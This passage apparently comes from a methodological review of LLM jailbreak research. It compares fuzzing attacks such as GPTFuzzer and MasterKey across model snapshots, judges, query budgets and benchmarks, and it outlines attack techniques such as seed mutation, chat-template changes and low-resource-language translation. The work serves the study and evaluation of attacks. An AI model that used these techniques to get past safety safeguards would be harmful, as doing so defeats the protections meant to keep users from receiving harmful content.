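Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a trillion comparisons, so the snapshots did differ on these attacks, though perhaps not on attacks in general. Each of the 16 types accounts for about 6 points of the total, so two types that never worked on the older snapshot and always worked on the newer one could explain the whole gap. A different set of attacks might show a smaller difference or the opposite one.

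The later snapshot was more vulnerable, so readers can't assume that an old result overstates the danger of a newer version. It was also the main hosted target in *LLM-Fuzzer*. Yu and colleagues give its full name, so readers can take its greater vulnerability into account. If a paper reported only "GPT-3.5", readers couldn't tell which of two quite different systems was the target.

Some pairs of snapshots differed less. The rates on two versions of GPT-4 were 9.56% and 8.05%, a gap of 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

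Open models have a similar problem, because people often run them in a quantised form, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. On a 4-bit version of the smallest Llama 2 model, the attacks succeeded 4% of the time with one popular software package and 30% with another. The name "Llama 2" alone therefore doesn't fully describe a target, even though anyone can download the weights.

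The judge model's version can also affect results. In another experiment, Evertz and colleagues asked GPT-4 snapshots to detect hateful tweets. The June 2023 snapshot caught 82% of them, and the January 2024 snapshot caught 41%. If a jailbreak researcher uses "GPT-4" as the judge without specifying a snapshot, an update could considerably change the measured success rate even if the attack and target stay the same.

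### LLM-Fuzzer before and after review

The main texts of the GPTFuzzer preprint and the USENIX Security version, *LLM-Fuzzer*, differ as follows:

| | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | One figure per test | Average of five runs, with the spread for the main results |
| Hosted target in the results | "ChatGPT" | A dated snapshot of GPT-3.5 |
| Requests for the one-at-a-time search | 46 that no seed prompt could crack on Llama 2 | 100 that no seed prompt could crack on Llama 2 or GPT-3.5 |
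| Alternative ways to select seeds | Three | Four, including the standard tree search |
| Rival attacks in the transfer test | Three, plus prompts written by people | Three |
| Tests against added defences | None | None |
| Limitations discussed | Four | One |

The repeated runs are a real improvement, and they show that the original result was evidently not luck. In the preprint, the best single prompt worked on 60% of requests against Llama 2. In the published version, the figure is 57.8%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, even though Yu and colleagues had removed every request that an existing prompt worked on.

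The extra seed-selection method is the unmodified version of the fuzzer's tree search. The preprint lacked this comparison, an obvious gap because the modified search is the fuzzer's main technical novelty. The researchers also improved their test of the five ways the fuzzer rewords prompts. In the preprint, they tested each one alone, but for publication they removed one at a time to see whether the fuzzer needed it.

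At least some of this work came after submission. The published version includes tests on Google's Gemma models, which came out on 21 February 2024, almost two weeks after the last submission deadline for that year's symposium. Reviewers may have asked for newer targets, or the authors may have added them unprompted. Authors also improve papers between preprint and submission, so none of these changes is proof that reviewers prompted them.

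Other changes made the paper weaker. In the preprint's transfer test, human-written prompts were the second most successful attack on commercial models, after the fuzzer itself. The published comparison leaves them out, so the fuzzer's advantage looks larger. The preprint's version of MasterKey was also a poor substitute for the real attack, because the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite an existing prompt five times instead of using the specially trained rewriting model that was central to MasterKey.

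The preprint also discussed limitations more fully than the published version. It noted that the fuzzer depends on human-written seeds, that a keyword filter could catch the harmful question because the fuzzer leaves it unchanged, that the judge makes mistakes, and that a vendor might block someone who sends so many queries. Only the point about the judge appears in the published discussion of limitations. The authors may have cut the others for space, since they moved several other details to appendices.

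Some published claims also go further than the results. After testing nine variants, Yu and colleagues conclude that their design is "the most superior among all potential design options". The best variant, which omits one kind of rewording, scored 55.6% against the full fuzzer's 57.8%. This 2.2-point gap could well be chance. If the variant's results varied as much between runs as the full fuzzer's did, the standard error of the difference is 2.99 × √(2/5), or 1.9 points.

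Even the model names contain a slip. The paper refers to a snapshot of GPT-3.5 ending in 0631, apparently a mistake for 0613.

### MasterKey's early preprint

MasterKey changed less between its first preprint and the NDSS paper, at least in the parts we can compare. The preprint, *JAILBREAKER* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), reported the same headline success rates as the NDSS paper, both for the new attack and for existing prompts. The researchers had already run each question with each existing prompt ten times for the preprint, to reduce the effect of randomness.

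Review therefore can't be the reason for the repeated attempts, though the venue might be. The preprint links to a project website with "ndss-masterkey" in its address, so the researchers probably had NDSS in mind before they posted it. A preprint like this doesn't reliably show what the work was like before the venue influenced it, because its authors had already written it for security reviewers.

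The preprint has an arithmetic problem that a careful reviewer could have raised. Five questions per category, 85 prompts and ten rounds should make 4,250 attempts per chatbot in each category. But Deng and colleagues report 400 successes in one category as 23.53%, which implies 1,700 attempts. A different number of rounds might explain the discrepancy, but anyone repeating the study needs to know which number is right.

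### Defences that respond to the attack

A vendor that learns about a fuzzer will probably train a filter on the fuzzer's prompts. An adapted test would build such a filter, run the fuzzer again on the protected model, and report the new success rate and how many extra queries the attack needed. Yu and colleagues suggest that developers use LLM-Fuzzer this way, to supply training examples for defences and then stress-test them, but their main experiments don't include such a test.

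Gong and colleagues tested PAPILLON against existing defences, which were not designed specifically to stop it. The tests show that the fuzzer gets past those defences, but not how long it would keep working once a vendor had studied it.

Machine-learning researchers have also studied this problem in tests of defenses. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, an ICLR paper, Qi et al. (2025) used case studies to show how easily a test can make a safeguard look more durable than it is. They urge researchers to limit their claims to well-defined threat models, as a security conference might.

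### How a long search exposes the judge

*LLM-Fuzzer* built its judge carefully. Four researchers spent about three days labelling 7,700 ChatGPT replies and voted on the doubtful ones. They trained a small language model on 80% of the labelled replies. The model's labels matched the human labels on 96.16% of the remaining replies, all of which were to questions that were not in the training data.

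That accuracy is good enough for a single test but may not be for a search of up to 500 queries. According to the preprint, the judge mislabeled 2.7% of non-jailbreak replies as jailbreaks. At that rate, a fuzzer that never produced a jailbreak would still register a success after 37 queries on average. Real searches on GPT-3.5 took about 225, so the judge must have had a lower error rate on those replies. But even an error rate of one in 500 would produce a false success in 63% of 500-query searches (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰).

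The researchers could have settled the question by reading the roughly 97 winning replies from each run, but the main text doesn't mention such a check. The other main result is much more reliable, because a judge with these error rates can explain at most a small part of a prompt's success on 89 of 100 requests.

Cruder judges can be wrong by far more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models and scored them in several ways. One kind of attack translates requests into languages for which models have little training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a keyword judge, but 2.7% according to a language model that followed a detailed scoring guide. This is probably because a keyword judge looks for English refusal phrases and counts anything else as a success, including a refusal in another language or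 a useless answer.

Keyword judges can also miss real jailbreaks. One in the GPTFuzzer preprint detected only 34% of them, so we can't correct old keyword-based success rates simply by lowering them all.

Nguyen and colleagues also sent harmful requests 100 times each, unchanged. The language-model judge marked at least one response as a success for half of the requests, and the keyword judge did so for every request. An attack that gets 100 tries should therefore have to beat 100 plain repetitions. This baseline takes very little compute and would show how much of a fuzzer's success comes from its mutations and how much from repetition.

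### Shared tests from the machine-learning side

The best-known benchmarks for comparing jailbreak attacks came from machine-learning conferences. HarmBench, from ICML 2024, supplies harmful requests and a model trained to judge the replies. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT appeared at NeurIPS the same year. JailbreakBench includes 100 requests and a public archive of jailbreak prompts. StrongREJECT scores how specific and convincing a reply is, as well as whether the model refused, so a vague or useless answer gets little credit.

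None of the four security conferences requires anything similar, so even two papers with excellent threat models may use different requests and judges. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evaluation methods in jailbreak papers into five types: human judges, an online toxicity-scoring service, language models, keywords and custom methods. Papers that use the same type may still apply it differently.

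Shared tests also make it easier to check an attack on requests that weren't used to develop it. *TurboFuzzLLM* developed prompts on HarmBench and then tried them on 100 new requests from JailbreakBench. Against GPT-4o, the full set of prompts worked on 97% of the new requests, but the best single prompt worked on only 69%. The second figure would be much more relevant to someone who planned to copy one prompt from the internet.

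Andriushchenko et al. (2025) released the code, logs and jailbreaks from their ICLR paper, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, in the JailbreakBench format. Several of the security papers shared less. A common format also saves other researchers from working out how each group stores its results.

A shared benchmark doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *TurboFuzzLLM* took the success rates of rival attacks from the HarmBench paper instead of running the attacks again. Its own fuzzer needed about 8,000 queries, double its usual budget, to succeed on every request against one version of GPT-4. The paper also omits results for many other models that were tested, citing "business constraints" and a lack of new insights. Readers can't check the second reason without those results. *TurboFuzzLLM* appeared at NAACL, so weak reporting also occurs outside security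 venues.

### GPTFuzzer in other people's hands

Researchers who rerun a fuzzer have no reason to flatter it. Since 2025, several groups have included GPTFuzzer in their comparisons, with very different results:

| Tested by | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-3.5, up to 500 queries per request | 97% |
| *SoK* | An older Mistral model | 74.5% |
| *SoK* | OpenAI's o1-mini | 9% |
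| *TurboFuzzLLM* | GPT-4o, 4,000 queries for 200 requests | 28% |
| *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) | Best single prompt, twelve open models | 60.6% |
| *TEMPLATEFUZZ* | Up to 50 queries per request | 16% |
| *TEMPLATEFUZZ* | Up to 100 queries per request | 30% |

The single-prompt result of 60.6% is close to what the original researchers found for Llama 2, which is mildly reassuring about their work.

The last two rows show how strongly the query budget affects the result. With a limit of 50 queries per request, GPTFuzzer succeeded on eight of 50 requests, using about nine queries for each success. With a limit of 100, it succeeded on 15, and the average rose to about 39. If the longer test continued the shorter one, the seven extra successes took about 72 queries each. A comparison would therefore favour attacks that work quickly or not at all if it stopped at 50 queries, and slow, persistent searches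 if it continued to 500.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts made two other attacks swap places in the ranking. A claim that one attack is better than another is incomplete without the number of attempts.

Most of these testers had their own fuzzer to promote, so they had little incentive to tune GPTFuzzer carefully. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* also compares attackers with different access. Its method alters the chat template, the formatting that marks where each message starts and ends. Someone running an open model can change the template, but a customer of a hosted chatbot usually can't. GPTFuzzer needs only black-box access, so a lower score doesn't necessarily make it the worse choice for an ordinary attacker.

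*SoK*, the IEEE symposium's comparison of existing attacks, is more neutral. Chu and colleagues published a similarly broad evaluation at ACL, a language-processing conference. Security and language-processing venues now both publish such comparisons, which the first fuzzing papers lacked, although Chu's team also works in security.

### Whether routine jailbreak papers are worth writing

A rigorous paper may still teach readers very little. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a blog post presented at ICLR in 2025, Rando argues that jailbreak research has become a new ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a collection of labelled images on which computer-vision researchers spent years competing for higher scores. Rando complains that jailbreak researchers take an attack known to work on a model, modify it slightly and report a success rate five points higher.

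Rando thinks a jailbreak paper at a main conference should reveal a weakness in a system that people believed was robust, or explore a new kind of target. Another fictional scenario or another way to encode a request does neither. A small change that gets an old jailbreak past a patch doesn't either, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

The post also includes replies from colleagues, some of whom said that authors are poor judges of their own paper's importance, so reviewers should help apply the standard. Others defended incremental work because it brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may eventually lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this but would prefer newcomers to work on more promising problems. A third reply was that models are becoming harder to jailbreak. Rando agrees that they are in practice, but attributes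 most of the progress to the extra components around commercial models and points out that people have still broken every system in some way.

By this standard, MasterKey's timing experiments do well because they revealed something about how commercial chatbots were protected. LLM-Fuzzer is harder to judge, because its seeds were known jailbreaks and it found more of the same general kind. The best argument for it is that later groups have used it to test newer models, but that argument is much weaker for a third or fourth fuzzer.

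The critique also gives a practical reason for rigour, since a small measured gain may not reflect a better attack. Suppose an old attack works on 80 of 100 requests and a new one on 85. If the two tests are independent, the standard error of the difference is √((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 100), or 5.4 percentage points, which is larger than the improvement. Comparing the attacks request by request could make the test more precise, but a change of judge or model snapshot could still easily shift the result by more than five points.
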